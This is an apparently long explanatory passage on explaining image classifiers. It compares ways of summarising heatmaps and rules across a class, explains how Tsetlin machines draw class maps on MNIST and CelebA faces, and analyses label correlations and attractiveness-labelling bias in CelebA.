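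One remedy is to align the heatmaps before comparing them. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes warping heatmaps of brain scans onto a standard brain and then clustering them. The standard face from John and colleagues could serve the same purpose for portraits. Neither would help with a watermark, because its position isn't fixed relative to the face or brain.

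Another remedy is to cluster attributions from the network's deep layers instead of pixel attributions. These layers tend to have separate channels for different features, so two images can be similar because the same channel mattered in both. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that this can also separate cues that overlap in the picture, such as a background texture and a colour cast.

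Delzer and Bender illustrate the problem with CelebA. They put a watermark in the bottom right corner of every image and made it bolder on most of the smiling faces. The network learned to use the boldness, sometimes ignoring the mouth completely. Because every image has the watermark in the same place, the heatmaps show the difference in boldness only in the size and sign of the evidence in that corner.

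The method worked well on a simpler task, in which half of the handwritten zeros were red and all other digits were white. The heatmaps for the zeros formed two clear groups, one for colour and one for shape. But in their wider comparison, Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and with severe imbalance, where very few images break the correlation. This is a serious limitation for a bias audit, because if almost every woman in the data wears lipstick and almost no man does, the few exceptions are the most informative faces and the hardest to find by clustering.

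### Rules made of named parts

If an explanation names the parts of an image, their position no longer matters. Segment Attribution Tables use this idea to calculate averages. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, use it to produce a list of rules. Their method is called GEPC and works as follows:

1. People mark the parts, such as head, wing and beak, in a small number of images.
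2. Software cuts every other image into small segments and finds a labelled image that looks similar. It matches the segments to that image by comparing features from several layers of a network, and each segment takes the name of the part it matches.
3. For each image, a search looks for *minimal sufficient explanations*. These are sets of segments that keep the class score above 90% of its original value when the rest of the image is blurred:

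$$\pi_c(N) > 0.9\,\pi_c(x)$$

Here $\pi_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ for the whole image and $\pi_c(N)$ is the score when only the segments in $N$ stay sharp. $N$ is minimal if removing any of its segments makes it insufficient. An image often has several such sets. GEPC looks for them with a *beam search*, which keeps only the most promising candidates at each step.

4. Replacing the segments with their names turns each set into a rule, such as "head and wing and beak".
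5. A greedy algorithm picks the rule that covers the most images, then the rule that covers the most of those remaining, and so on until it has covered them all.

The last step determines what an auditor gets to see. Suppose that "head and body" is sufficient in 70 of 100 horse photographs, "rider and hurdle" in 40 and "watermark" in 20. The algorithm picks "head and body" first. If 18 of the remaining 30 photographs have a sufficient watermark and the other 12 a sufficient rider and hurdle, the final list is:

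| Rule | Sufficient in | Newly covered |
|---|---|---|
| Head and body | 70 | 70 |
| Watermark | 20 | 18 |
| Rider and hurdle | 40 | 12 |

"Rider and hurdle" comes last even though it is sufficient twice as often as the watermark. More seriously, if "head and body" were also sufficient in all 20 watermarked photographs, the watermark would cover no additional photographs and would never enter the list. A short list of rules can therefore leave out a shortcut that is sufficient on its own. The shortcut also needs its own label to be identified in a rule. The bird and car images have nine labels each, including "background", and a watermark would probably be labelled as background.

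Rathore and Tadepalli tested the method on three collections. CUB-200 has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and Stanford Cars has 16,185 photographs of 196 car models. In both, people labelled the parts in 15% of the images of each class. The third, PartImageNet, has about 24,000 images in 158 classes and came with part labels, which made it possible to check the matching. On average, 84.28% of the segments received the right name.

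Coverage figures come from a closely related method by the same group, which Vasu, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) describe in *Beyond Local Explanations*. It requires 95% of the original score instead of 90%. They derived the rules from training images and then measured the share of test images in which at least one sufficient set matched a rule. These are the results for ResNet101, which had the highest coverage of their three networks:

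| Dataset | Names available | Mean coverage per class | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20k (scenes) | 150 | 53.5% | 25.3 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 9 | 59.2% | 11.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 9 | 99.3% | 1.3 |

Vasu, Rathore and Tadepalli attribute the low coverage of scenes to the larger vocabulary and to the variety of objects that share a name, such as beds. Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because coverage differs between birds and cars, which have the same number of names. Cars are rigid, which probably helps. For kitchens, the rule "background, cabinet and wall" covered 15% of the training images but only 3% of the test images, so some rules describe the training images better than the class.

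High coverage does not guarantee a short explanation either. One car model, the 2012 Aston Martin Virage Coupe, needed 17 rules to cover all its images. The car classes average about 83 photographs, so if this class is typical in size, each rule accounts for about five images.

A minimal sufficient explanation shows that the remaining parts are enough, but not that the network needs them. The part names also leave out a lot of detail. "Head, wing and beak" would fit most birds, and Rathore and Tadepalli acknowledge that the same explanation may hold for several classes. They also tried rules about how parts are arranged, such as "head above body", which restore some of the lost position information. These rules covered more images than the plain ones did on birds and cars, but not on ImageNet.

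### Shapes, sizes and signs

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) describes the evidence by its size and outline, without needing part labels. The software finds connected regions that are darker or brighter than their surroundings, at every level of brightness, and fills in their holes. These shapes fit inside one another, as a pupil fits inside an eye. Each shape gets one of eight sizes, from under 1% of the image to more than half of it, and one of six geometries: elongated, circle, triangle, rectangle, polygon or complex.

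The method then estimates a Shapley value for each shape, replacing absent shapes with grey. A "small circle" means the same thing in any image, so the values can be added up over a class. Prabhakaran and colleagues first divide each value $\hat\phi_i$ by the total size of all the values in its image, plus a tiny constant $\varepsilon$ that prevents division by zero:

$$\tilde\phi_i = \frac{\hat\phi_i}{\sum_j |\hat\phi_j| + \varepsilon}$$

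They then add up the positive and negative evidence separately for each combination of geometry and size. For small circles, say, let $p_k$ be the sum of the positive rescaled values in image $k$, and let $q_k$ be the sum of the negative ones with their minus signs dropped. Over the $N$ images of a class, the two totals are:

$$G^{+} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_N}{N}$$

$$G^{-} = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_N}{N}$$

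Suppose each of 100 images has one small circle, with a value of +0.3 in 80 images and −0.5 in the other 20. Then $G^+$ is 0.24 and $G^-$ is 0.10. A plain average would be 0.14, which wouldn't show that small circles count against the class in a fifth of the images. Neither $G^+$ nor $G^-$ shows how many images contribute to it, because a value of +0.24 in every image would give the same $G^+$. As in absolute aggregation, both sums are divided by the total number of images, so a rare shape scores low even if its values are large.

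The published class-level results give only the geometry of the highest-scoring shapes and omit the two totals. Some of the results are plausible. For rivers, 50% of these shapes were elongated, and for highways, 70% were complex. But circles made up 64% for round smooth galaxies, 66% for barred spirals and 70% for tightly wound spirals without a bar. These summaries are nearly the same, even though the three classes look different and the network has to tell them apart. The paper also gives two different figures for the share of rectangles for street signs, 46.2% in the text and 10% in the table.

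The evidence for MorphoSHAP's explanations of single images is better. In a study, 43 participants chose them as the easiest to interpret in 60.1% of trials, against 15.2% for Grad-CAM. This does not show that the class summaries are good. Prabhakaran and colleagues warn that the method may work less well when a network relies on fine textures. The vocabulary also leaves out colour, so lips with and without lipstick could both be described as "small, elongated".

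### Keeping the local explanations and asking questions

Each of these summaries discards information before anyone asks a question. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) instead stores the local explanations in a database and calculates a summary on request. The database holds minimal sufficient explanations for ADE20k scenes. A user types a question in plain English, a language model turns it into a database query, and the system returns statistics with example images. For a question about which objects appear with sculptures in living rooms, it returned walls in 80% of the relevant images and sofas in 60%. The output also includes counts, which show that these percentages come from only 15 images.

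Vasu and Mangannavar trained the language model on 50,000 artificial examples built from 24 types of question. The main model, Gemma 2 9B, was then tested by running its queries and comparing the results with the correct ones:

| Test | Questions | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar types of question | 500 | 95.2% |
| New dataset (Pascal VOC) | 500 | 89.6% |
| Unfamiliar wording or query structure | 300 | 35.0% |

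A simpler program that looked for fixed patterns of words got 74.4% of the familiar questions right. The language model's advantage was largest on questions with spelling mistakes, where it scored 79.6% against the simpler program's 48.7%.

The failures are difficult to notice. In the test with unfamiliar questions, 99.3% of the queries ran without an error, but only 35.0% returned the right result. When the model can't express a question, it tends to produce the nearest query it can. Vasu and Mangannavar call this graceful degradation, but an auditor would receive a plausible answer to a different question. Informal questions returned the right result only 12% of the time, and one group of comparative questions never did. Even among the familiar types, questions about combinations of objects, which matter when labels occur together, succeeded only 49% of the time. All these figures measure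 whether the system translates the question correctly. If the stored explanations misrepresent the classifier, even a correct query will reproduce the error.

### One summary or several

The methods differ in what they preserve:

| Method | Position | Frequency | Sign | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged heatmap | Kept | Mixed with strength | Can cancel out | Lost |
| SpRAy | Kept | Size of each group | Kept if the heatmaps have signs | Lost |
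| GEPC | Lost, except in rules about arrangement | Images newly covered by each rule | Only evidence for the class | Part names |
| MorphoSHAP | Lost | Mixed with strength | Separate totals | Size and outline |
| GLARE, as tested | Lost | Number of images | Only evidence for the class | Object names |

Discarding position is an advantage for a watermark that moves around, but it can be a drawback for faces, because position separates the upper lip from the chin when no one has labelled the parts. No method in the table records colour, so none could establish by itself that a network uses lipstick rather than the shape of the mouth. With SpRAy and GLARE, the user can at least trace the results back to the photographs, where the colour is visible.

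Several summaries per class also make classes harder to compare. Two averaged heatmaps can be compared with a single correlation, but if each class has four groups, someone must first decide which groups in one class correspond to which in the other. Separating the "yes" and "no" faces for each of CelebA's 40 labels gives 80 sets of images, so four groups in each would produce 320 summaries. Smaller groups also rest on fewer images, and the summary of a single image is just a local explanation.

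A practical compromise is to cluster the heatmaps and then average them within each group, as the Alzheimer's study did. In the horse example at the start, this would give one map with 0.9 of the evidence on the corner and another with all of it on the animal. Both maps describe real photographs, as long as they are reported with their group sizes, 20 and 80.

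## How does a Tsetlin machine draw a picture of a class from its own rules?

Software can draw a *class map* from a Tsetlin machine by overlaying all the rules in favour of a class. It doesn't need explanations of single images, which are the starting point for averaged heatmaps, clusters of heatmaps and rules about named parts. A class map can also show colour, which those summaries lose, so in principle it could distinguish red lips from pale ones.

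Granmo introduced the machine in *The Tsetlin Machine* (2018). Its name comes from the Tsetlin automaton, a simple learning device that dates from 1961.

### Rules that vote

The machine takes a list of yes/no features as input. A *literal* is either a feature or its negation, which is true when the feature is false. A clause joins some of the literals with AND, and it matches an input if all of those literals are true.

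Glimsdal and Granmo (2021), in *Coalesced Multi-Output Tsetlin Machines with Clause Sharing*, give an example with film reviews, where each feature is the presence of a word. These four clauses decide whether a review is positive:

| Clause | Vote |
|---|---|
| "good" AND "movie" | +1 |
| NOT "bad" | +1 |
| "horrible" AND "popcorn" | −1 |
| "bad" | −1 |

The review "The movie was good, and I had popcorn" matches the first two clauses and neither of the others. Its score is 2, so the machine labels it positive. One of the two votes comes from a clause that matches because a word is absent.

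Later versions give each clause a weight. The score of class $i$, called its *class sum*, is

$$v_i = \sum_k w_{ik}\, c_k$$

where $c_k$ is 1 if clause $k$ matches the input and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of clause $k$ for class $i$. A clause with a positive weight votes for the class, and one with a negative weight votes against it. In a multi-label task, a sum above zero means "yes".

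### How training builds the rules

Each clause has one Tsetlin automaton for every literal. The automaton is a counter that runs from 1 to $2N$, and the clause includes the literal when the counter is above $N$. Training moves the counters up and down, one example at a time. For a clause that votes for a class, there are four cases:

- **The clause matches an example of the class.** The counters of all true literals go up, and those of false literals occasionally go down. The clause becomes a more detailed copy of the pattern.
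- **The clause fails to match an example of the class.** All its counters occasionally go down. The clause loses literals, so it matches more examples.
- **The clause matches an example from outside the class.** The counters of excluded literals that are false in this example go up. Once the clause includes one of them, it no longer matches the example.
- **The clause correctly fails to match an example from outside the class.** Nothing changes.

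"Occasionally" means with probability $1/s$, where $s$ is a setting called specificity. A higher $s$ produces more detailed patterns.

Training also leaves many clauses alone. For an example that belongs to the class, the chance of updating a clause is

$$\frac{T - v}{2T}$$

where $v$ is the class sum, cut off at $-T$ and $T$. If the threshold $T$ is 4, the chance is one half at a class sum of 0, one quarter at 2, and zero at 4. An example that already has enough votes therefore causes no further learning, and the clauses remain available for patterns that the machine still gets wrong.

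### From pixels to patches

A photograph first has to become a list of yes/no features. For MNIST's greyscale handwritten digits, Shende and colleagues compare each pixel with one brightness threshold. For colour images they use a *thermometer code*, which records a 1 for each of several thresholds that a value reaches. With thresholds at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, for example, 5.5 becomes 1111100000 (Blakely and Granmo, 2020, *Closed-Form Expressions for Global and Local Interpretation of Tsetlin Machines*). Shende and colleagues use eight levels each for red, green and blue. A clause can then require a range of colours, such as "red at level 5 or higher, but NOT at level 7 or higher".

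The original machine compares each clause with the whole image, so a pattern that moves by a few pixels may need a new clause. *The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues, 2019) shrinks each clause to a small square and slides it across the image. A clause that matches at one or more positions votes once. A 10 × 10 square has 19 × 19 = 361 possible positions on a 28 × 28 digit, and a 3 × 3 square has 62 × 62 = 3,844 on a 64 × 64 photograph.

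A clause for a short dark edge might match an eyebrow as well as a lip. The machine therefore adds the position of each patch to its features, again in thermometer code. Shende and colleagues use an example with seven positions, numbered 0 to 6, and six bits:

| Position | Code | Does it match a clause that includes bits 1 and 4? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000000 | No |
| 1 | 100000 | No |
| 2 | 110000 | No |
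| 3 | 111000 | No |
| 4 | 111100 | Yes |
| 5 | 111110 | Yes |
| 6 | 111111 | Yes |

Only the last included bit matters, and it sets a lower limit on the position. Negated bits set an upper limit. If the clause also includes NOT bit 6, it can match only at positions 4 and 5. Vertical position is coded the same way, so the horizontal and vertical limits together confine a clause to a rectangle. With 100 pixels and 18 position bits in each direction, an MNIST clause can include any of 136 features and their negations, or 272 literals.

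The resulting rules can be easy to read. Granmo and colleagues print four clauses for the digit 0, each with its allowed positions. One contains the upper left curve and can match only in a small area near the upper left of the image. The other three contain the remaining curves, and together the four form a ring. However, Granmo and colleagues chose these four to show that the rules can be readable, and the machine has 8,000 clauses per digit.

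### One pool of clauses for all classes

In early Tsetlin machines each class had its own clauses, so the machine had to learn a pattern twice if two classes shared it. In Glimsdal and Granmo's *coalesced* machine, all classes share a single pool of clauses. Each clause has a separate weight for each class and can vote for one class and against another.

Sharing clauses between classes helps most when there are few clauses. On Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, sharing raised accuracy from 71.99% to 89.66% with 50 clauses per class, but only from 96.08% to 96.33% with 8,000. A shared clause that has positive weights for two classes appears in the class maps of both.

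Shende and colleagues use a convolutional coalesced Tsetlin machine. They describe one algorithm for explaining a single image and another for drawing a picture of a class.

### Explaining one image

The local algorithm redraws the clauses that voted for the class:

1. Take every clause with a positive weight for the class.
2. Compare it with every patch of the image.
3. Wherever it matches, place its pattern on a blank canvas. In a black-and-white image, a pixel gets +1 if the clause requires it to be on, −1 if the clause requires it to be off, and 0 if the clause doesn't mention it.
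4. Multiply the pattern by the weight of the clause.
5. Add up the contributions of all the clauses.

For colour images, the software first converts the thermometer bits back into colour values. Shende and colleagues leave the details to each application.

The advantage over Grad-CAM is that every clause in the picture voted for the class on this image. On faces, the result partly recreates the photograph, while a heatmap only marks a region. Shende and colleagues show their pictures next to heatmaps from FullGrad, a method that combines gradients from all layers of a neural network. This comparison varies both the explanation method and the model, because the heatmaps explain a ResNet50 network and the pictures explain a Tsetlin machine.

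The picture's brightness doesn't match the votes exactly, though. A clause with weight 2 that matches 30 patches of plain background adds 2 to the class sum, but the algorithm draws it 30 times. A clause with 60 pixel literals also colours more of the canvas than one with five, even if their weights are equal. This matters in large machines because large pools of clauses tend to produce long ones, as Abeyrathna, Abouzeid and colleagues (2023) point out in *Building Concise Logical Patterns by Constraining Tsetlin Machine Clause Size*. They also find long clauses harder to interpret and propose limiting their length.

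### Drawing a whole class

Blakely and Granmo describe a class by counting how many of the clauses that vote for it include each feature. They object that reading all the clauses doesn't scale to thousands of them. Counting works when every feature has a fixed place, as each pixel does in the original machine, but in a convolutional machine, "top left pixel of the patch" could be almost anywhere in the image.

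The position limits narrow down where a clause can match, but they may still allow dozens of positions. Shende and colleagues solve this with *patch counting*, which records how often each clause matches at each position during training. Dividing these counts by their total gives the share of matches at each position. They plot the counts for two randomly chosen clauses and report that most clauses specialise in one region of the image.

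The class map then takes four steps:

1. Take every clause with a positive weight for the class, whether or not any particular photograph triggers it.
2. Place its pattern at every allowed position, multiplied by the share of matches there.
3. Multiply by the weight of the clause.
4. Add up the contributions of all the clauses.

As a formula, the value of the map for class $i$ at pixel $u$ is

$$G_i(u) = \sum_{k:\,w_{ik}>0} w_{ik} \sum_{p} V_{kp}\, P_k(u-p)$$

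Here $V_{kp}$ is clause $k$'s share of matches at position $p$, and $P_k(u-p)$ is the value of its pattern at pixel $u$ when the pattern is at position $p$. (The printed pseudocode overwrites the picture at each clause, which would leave only the last one. The accompanying text describes a sum.)

Suppose a clause has weight 3 for a class, with 80% of its matches at one position and 20% at another. Its pattern goes onto the map with strength 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 at the first position and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 at the second. If the positions are next to each other, the two copies overlap and a sharp edge in the clause looks blurred on the map.

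On the class map, each clause's shares add up to 1 however often it matches, so a rare clause can appear as strong as a common one. An average of local pictures would make the rare clause fainter. Suppose that two clauses each have weight 3 for Smiling and always match at a single position, but one matches 900 of 1,000 smiling faces and the other only 20. Averaging the local pictures would give them strengths of 2.7 and 0.06, while both have strength 3 on the class map. Like Hinns and Martens's relative aggregation, the map keeps a rare shortcut visible but doesn't show that it is rare. In practice the map may differ less from the average, because training raises a clause's weight after correct matches, so a clause that matches often has more chances to gain weight.

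Shende and colleagues call the map an approximation because a clause that can match anywhere in a range has no single correct place. There are two other reasons for caution. The counts build up while the clause is still changing, so some may come from an earlier version of it. They are also kept per clause, not per class, so if a clause matches smiling faces mostly at the mouth and other faces mostly at the chin, the Smiling map uses the counts from both.

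Adding the clauses together also hides which ones occur together, just as averaging heatmaps does, but an auditor can still go back to the separate clauses. Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo (2026), in *torchtsetlin*, a software library for Tsetlin machines, show the most heavily weighted MNIST clauses one by one, as 10 × 10 templates with their weights.

### Colours

The MNIST maps are red, blue and black. Red marks pixels that clauses for the digit require to contain ink, and blue marks pixels that they require to be blank. A blue centre on the map for 0 means that clauses voting for 0 require an empty centre, so blue is not evidence against the digit.

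Shende and colleagues describe black as "don't care", meaning that no clause mentions the pixel. Black can also result from cancellation, because the map subtracts the blue total from the red one. If some clauses for 7, with a total strength of 50, require a crossbar, and others with the same total strength require those pixels to be blank, the crossbar comes out black.

On the face maps, the colours are those of the pixels that the clauses describe, so red and blue no longer have this meaning.

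### What scaling removes

The totals have no upper limit, so Shende and colleagues rescale each picture before displaying it:

$$G_{\text{norm}}(u) = \begin{cases} G(u)/G_{\max} & \text{if } G(u) \ge 0 \\ G(u)/|G_{\min}| & \text{if } G(u) < 0 \end{cases}$$

The strongest positive value becomes 1 and the strongest negative value becomes −1. This makes weak maps visible, but it also removes the difference between strong and weak evidence. Suppose that the clause with weight 3 for class A also has weight 2 for class B, and that it is the only clause voting for either class:

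| | Weight | Strength at main position | Strength at other position | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1 and 0.25 |
| Class B | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1 and 0.25 |

The two pictures are identical. With many clauses, this still happens whenever the positive weights for one class are a fixed multiple of those for the other. Real weights are unlikely to be exactly proportional, but nearly proportional weights give nearly identical pictures. Equal brightness in two pictures therefore doesn't show that a feature contributes equally to both scores.

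Scaling can also make a class look well learned when it isn't. *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines* includes word maps for emotions in online comments, scaled in the same way. The largest words for grief, such as "die", "mourn" and "RIP", are sensible, but with two of the three training methods tested, the machine's F1 score for grief was zero. (F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true cases found.) The rules had captured suitable words, but their votes were not enough to produce correct "yes" answers, which a scaled map cannot show.

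Positive and negative values have separate scales, so if the highest value is 200 and the lowest is −2, both appear at full intensity, the first in red and the second in blue. In their local pictures of faces, Shende and colleagues also scale the three colour channels separately. If they do the same for the class maps, a tint may partly reflect the scaling, so it is better to look for the colour of lipstick in the clauses themselves.

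### The votes against a class

The map leaves out every clause with a negative weight. Suppose a second clause has weight −1 for class A and −5 for class B. For an image that matches both clauses, the class sums are 3 − 1 = 2 for A and 2 − 5 = −3 for B. The machine therefore predicts A but not B, although their maps are identical.

These missing votes can be a large part of the evidence. *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* (2025) counts the clauses that matched one picture of a ship. Every class, including the correct one, had matching clauses that voted against it, and the animal classes had the most. The clauses gave strong evidence that the picture did not show an animal, but weaker evidence for any particular class. Positive maps would show only this weaker evidence.

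This could hide the bias an auditor is looking for. For example, a clause for red lips with weight −8 for Male could be enough to turn the answer to "no", but the Male map would leave it out. Lipstick would affect the map only if clauses voting for Male required the lips not to be red.

The omission of negative clauses is easy to correct. For text, *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines* subtracts the evidence in the negative clauses from the evidence in the positive clauses before scaling. For faces, it keeps the original procedure, so its CelebA maps still show only positive votes.

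### Accuracy on digits and faces

A class map is of little use if the machine classifies badly. Shende and colleagues trained theirs on two datasets:

| | MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 10 digits, single-label | 7 face labels, multi-label |
| Image size | 28 × 28, black and white | 64 × 64, colour |
| Clauses | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Patch | 10 × 10 | 3 × 3 |
| Threshold $T$ | 3,125 | 40,000 |
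| Specificity $s$ | 10 | 27 |
| Result | 98.5% accuracy | 86.56% F1 |

The MNIST result is good but not the best for this type of model. Glimsdal and Granmo reached 99.03% with the same number of clauses, threshold and specificity, but a more elaborate way of turning pixels into bits. Thambawita and colleagues report 99.11% for a convolutional machine with 2,000 clauses per digit.

For CelebA, Shende and colleagues chose seven roughly balanced labels, including Smiling, High Cheekbones and Male, and trained a ResNet50 on the same data for comparison:

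| | Tsetlin machine | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 86.56% | 88.07% |
| Accuracy | 86.50% | 88.82% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 93.60% | 94.87% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 93.47% | 94.83% |

The Tsetlin machine scores one to two and a half points lower on every measure, a small loss in exchange for readable rules. The aligned faces probably help, because the mouth is always in about the same place, which makes position limits useful. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, Sharma, Yadav and colleagues (2021), in *Drop Clause*, got only 69.3% accuracy from a convolutional Tsetlin machine with 60,000 clauses. Randomly switching off half the clauses in each round of training raised this to 75.1%.

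The Smiling and High Cheekbones maps from this CelebA machine look much alike. The setting $q$, which controls how often training corrects clauses for labels that an image doesn't have, could affect such similarities. According to *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines*, with $M$ labels, each absent label triggers a correction with probability $q/(M-1)$ times the usual chance of an update. Shende and colleagues used $q = 4$ with seven labels, so $q/(M-1)$ was 4/6, or about 0.67.

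When $q$ is low, a clause that votes for Smiling can match many unsmiling faces before training corrects it. The machine then detects most of the smiles but also labels many unsmiling faces as smiling, so recall is high and precision is low. When $q$ is high, recall is low and precision is high. Shende and colleagues found that $q$ greatly affects performance in multi-label tasks but makes no significant difference in single-label ones. They did not compare class maps at different values of $q$. A higher value might make the maps of related labels more distinct, since corrections add literals that distinguish the labels.

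### Rare labels

Shende and colleagues used only seven labels because they found the machine highly sensitive to imbalance, especially in multi-label data. Most CelebA labels are far from balanced, so they considered the method unsuitable for the full dataset.

This seems to conflict with Glimsdal and Granmo, who describe the coalesced machine as highly robust to imbalance. When they removed 90% of the positive film reviews from the training data, its accuracy fell by 2.8 points, compared with 30.5 for an older machine that doesn't share clauses. But each review had only one correct answer. They also tested both machines on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, where the coalesced machine did better than the older one on the common classes but had an F1 of 0.04 or lower on each of the four classes with 80 examples or fewer.

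*Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines* returns to the problem with all 40 CelebA labels and 80,000 clauses. With the original training rule, the average F1 score across the labels was 55.2%. Some maps were also poor: the one for Wearing Earrings contained no pattern specific to earrings, and the one for Wearing Necktie concentrated on the face.

The new training rule starts from a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. For each clause, the software calculates how the loss would change if the clause switched from matching to not matching, or the reverse. The larger the change, the more likely the clause is to be updated. This rule doesn't need $q$, and it can use a loss designed for rare labels, which gives less weight to easy "no" answers. With this loss, average F1 rose to 63.9%. For Bald, which applies to 2.3% of the faces, it rose from 30.0% to 57.4%. The maps for earrings and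 neckties also improved, judging by eye. A poor class map can therefore result from a poorly trained classifier rather than a fault in the drawing method.

Training involves chance, so two machines trained on the same data with the same settings end up with different clauses and slightly different maps. The published maps for the 40 labels are averages over ten machines. That is sensible for comparing training rules, but an auditor who wants to know what one machine has learned needs that machine's map.

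## Which face labels go together in CelebA, and why?

Smiling and High Cheekbones are strongly correlated in CelebA, and their Tsetlin class maps look much alike. The meaning of this similarity depends partly on which labels occur together in the dataset, and on whether they do so because of faces themselves, social customs or the way the images were labelled.

### What the dataset contains

CelebA consists of 202,599 photographs of about ten thousand celebrities, about twenty each. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced the dataset and says only that a professional labelling company supplied the 40 yes/no labels. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) notes that no description of the labelling process exists. Outsiders don't know whether the annotators had written definitions, or whether one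 person filled in all 40 labels for a face.

The label Male records how a face looked to an annotator. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, interpret it this way, and Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, accordingly write "male-perceived" and "female-perceived". The label does not record gender identity and has no category for non-binary people. Li and Abd-Almageed (2022), in *CAT*, count 94,509 female-perceived and 68,261 male-perceived faces in the training set.

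A companion dataset, CelebAMask-HQ, adds outlines of facial regions, which can be used to measure how much of a heatmap falls on the lips or the hair. To make it, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *MaskGAN*, had annotators outline 19 classes of region by hand on 30,000 high-resolution CelebA photographs. The annotators guessed the shape of partly hidden parts, so the outline of an eyebrow under a fringe can contain hair. The cheeks, forehead and chin all belong to one class, skin. The 30,000 photographs are not a random sample. Prabhu, Yap and colleagues (2019), in *Covering up bias in CelebA-like datasets with Markov blankets*, call them "cherry-picked" and argue that they inherit CelebA's biases.

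### The strongest correlations

In May 2026, Park and He published an audit of the whole dataset. They computed the correlation between every pair of labels except those involving Attractive, which they studied separately. These are some of their results:

| Labels | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Heavy Makeup and Wearing Lipstick | 0.802 |
| Smiling and High Cheekbones | 0.683 |
| Double Chin and Chubby | 0.534 |
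| Goatee and Sideburns | 0.513 |
| Male and Wearing Necktie | 0.330 |
| Young and Wearing Lipstick | 0.252 |
| Male and Heavy Makeup | −0.667 |
| Male and Wearing Lipstick | −0.789 |

A correlation can be turned back into a share of faces. If one label applies to a share $p$ of the faces and another to a share $q$, the share with both is

$$pq + r\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

In CelebA, 47.0% of the faces are labeled as wearing lipstick and 38.4% as having heavy makeup. The correlation between the two labels is 0.802 and the product of their standard deviations is 0.243, so the share of faces with both is about 0.470 × 0.384 + 0.802 × 0.243 ≈ 0.375. About 98% of the faces with heavy makeup therefore also have lipstick, and about 80% of the faces with lipstick also have heavy makeup. The correlation would be only 0.84 even if every face with heavy makeup had lipstick.

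The correlation between Male and Wearing Lipstick is also close to its lower limit, which is −0.80 at these label frequencies. About 80% of female-perceived faces wear lipstick, compared with fewer than 1% of male-perceived faces. A rule that labeled every face without lipstick male and every other face female would match the Male label on about 88% of the photographs.

### Seven clusters and the label "Attractive"

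Park and He grouped the labels by first turning each correlation $r$ into a distance, $(1-r)/2$, which is 0 for labels that always agree and 1 for labels that always disagree. They then repeatedly merged the clusters whose members were closest on average, and stopped at seven clusters because having more brought little improvement.

Next, they assigned each photograph to the cluster with the largest share of its labels present in the photograph. They then used logistic regression to estimate how likely a photograph was to be labeled Attractive, given its cluster and perceived sex. The last two columns below show these probabilities. Park and He report some of them, and the rest are calculated from their coefficients.

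| Cluster | Labels | Female-perceived | Male-perceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavy Makeup, Wearing Lipstick, Wearing Earrings, Wearing Necklace, Young, Smiling, High Cheekbones, Mouth Slightly Open, No Beard, Arched Eyebrows, Big Lips, Blond Hair, Wavy Hair, Rosy Cheeks, Oval Face, Pointy Nose | 0.747 | 0.284 |
| 2 | Brown Hair, Bangs | 0.604 | 0.404 |
| 3 | Pale Skin | 0.779 | 0.497 |
| 4 | Narrow Eyes, Blurry | 0.270 | 0.100 |
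| 5 | Black Hair, Straight Hair, Bushy Eyebrows | 0.642 | 0.393 |
| 6 | Male, Goatee, Mustache, Sideburns, 5 o'Clock Shadow, Gray Hair, Bald, Receding Hairline, Chubby, Double Chin, Big Nose, Bags Under Eyes, Eyeglasses, Wearing Necktie | 0.059 | 0.099 |
| 7 | Wearing Hat | 0.346 | 0.135 |

Female-perceived faces are more likely than male-perceived ones to carry the label in every cluster except Cluster 6. Between Clusters 1 and 6, the probability of carrying it falls from 0.747 to 0.059 for female-perceived faces and from 0.284 to 0.099 for male-perceived ones. Because the male-perceived probability starts lower and has less room to fall, comparing odds is fairer. The odds in Cluster 6 are 0.021 times those in Cluster 1 for female-perceived faces and 0.277 times for male-perceived ones, a thirteenfold difference (95% confidence interval 6 to 28). Park and He consider this consistent with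 a double standard, in which women must look young and feminine to count as attractive and men have more latitude.

The result is based on very few photographs of female-perceived people. The regression has a separate term for every combination of cluster and perceived sex, so each estimate is a proportion, and its standard error shows how many photographs it was calculated from. The estimate of 0.059 corresponds to about 7 of 119 photographs. When Park and He repeated the clustering without the label Male, the pattern persisted, but only 255 of the 21,030 photographs in the equivalent cluster were female-perceived.

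Those few women may also differ from the men in ways besides sex. A man can be in Cluster 6 because of labels for a goatee, a moustache and sideburns, whereas a woman would usually need labels for age or weight, so the comparison may be partly between bearded men and older or heavier women. Park and He acknowledge this possibility, and that their results don't show that comparable people would get different labels because of their perceived sex.

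The assignment rule adds another distortion by favouring small clusters. Brown hair alone gives a photograph half the labels in Cluster 2, so a brown-haired man needs more than half of the fourteen labels in Cluster 6 to be assigned there. A hat gives a score of 1 for Cluster 7, which no other cluster's score can exceed.

### Predicting attractiveness

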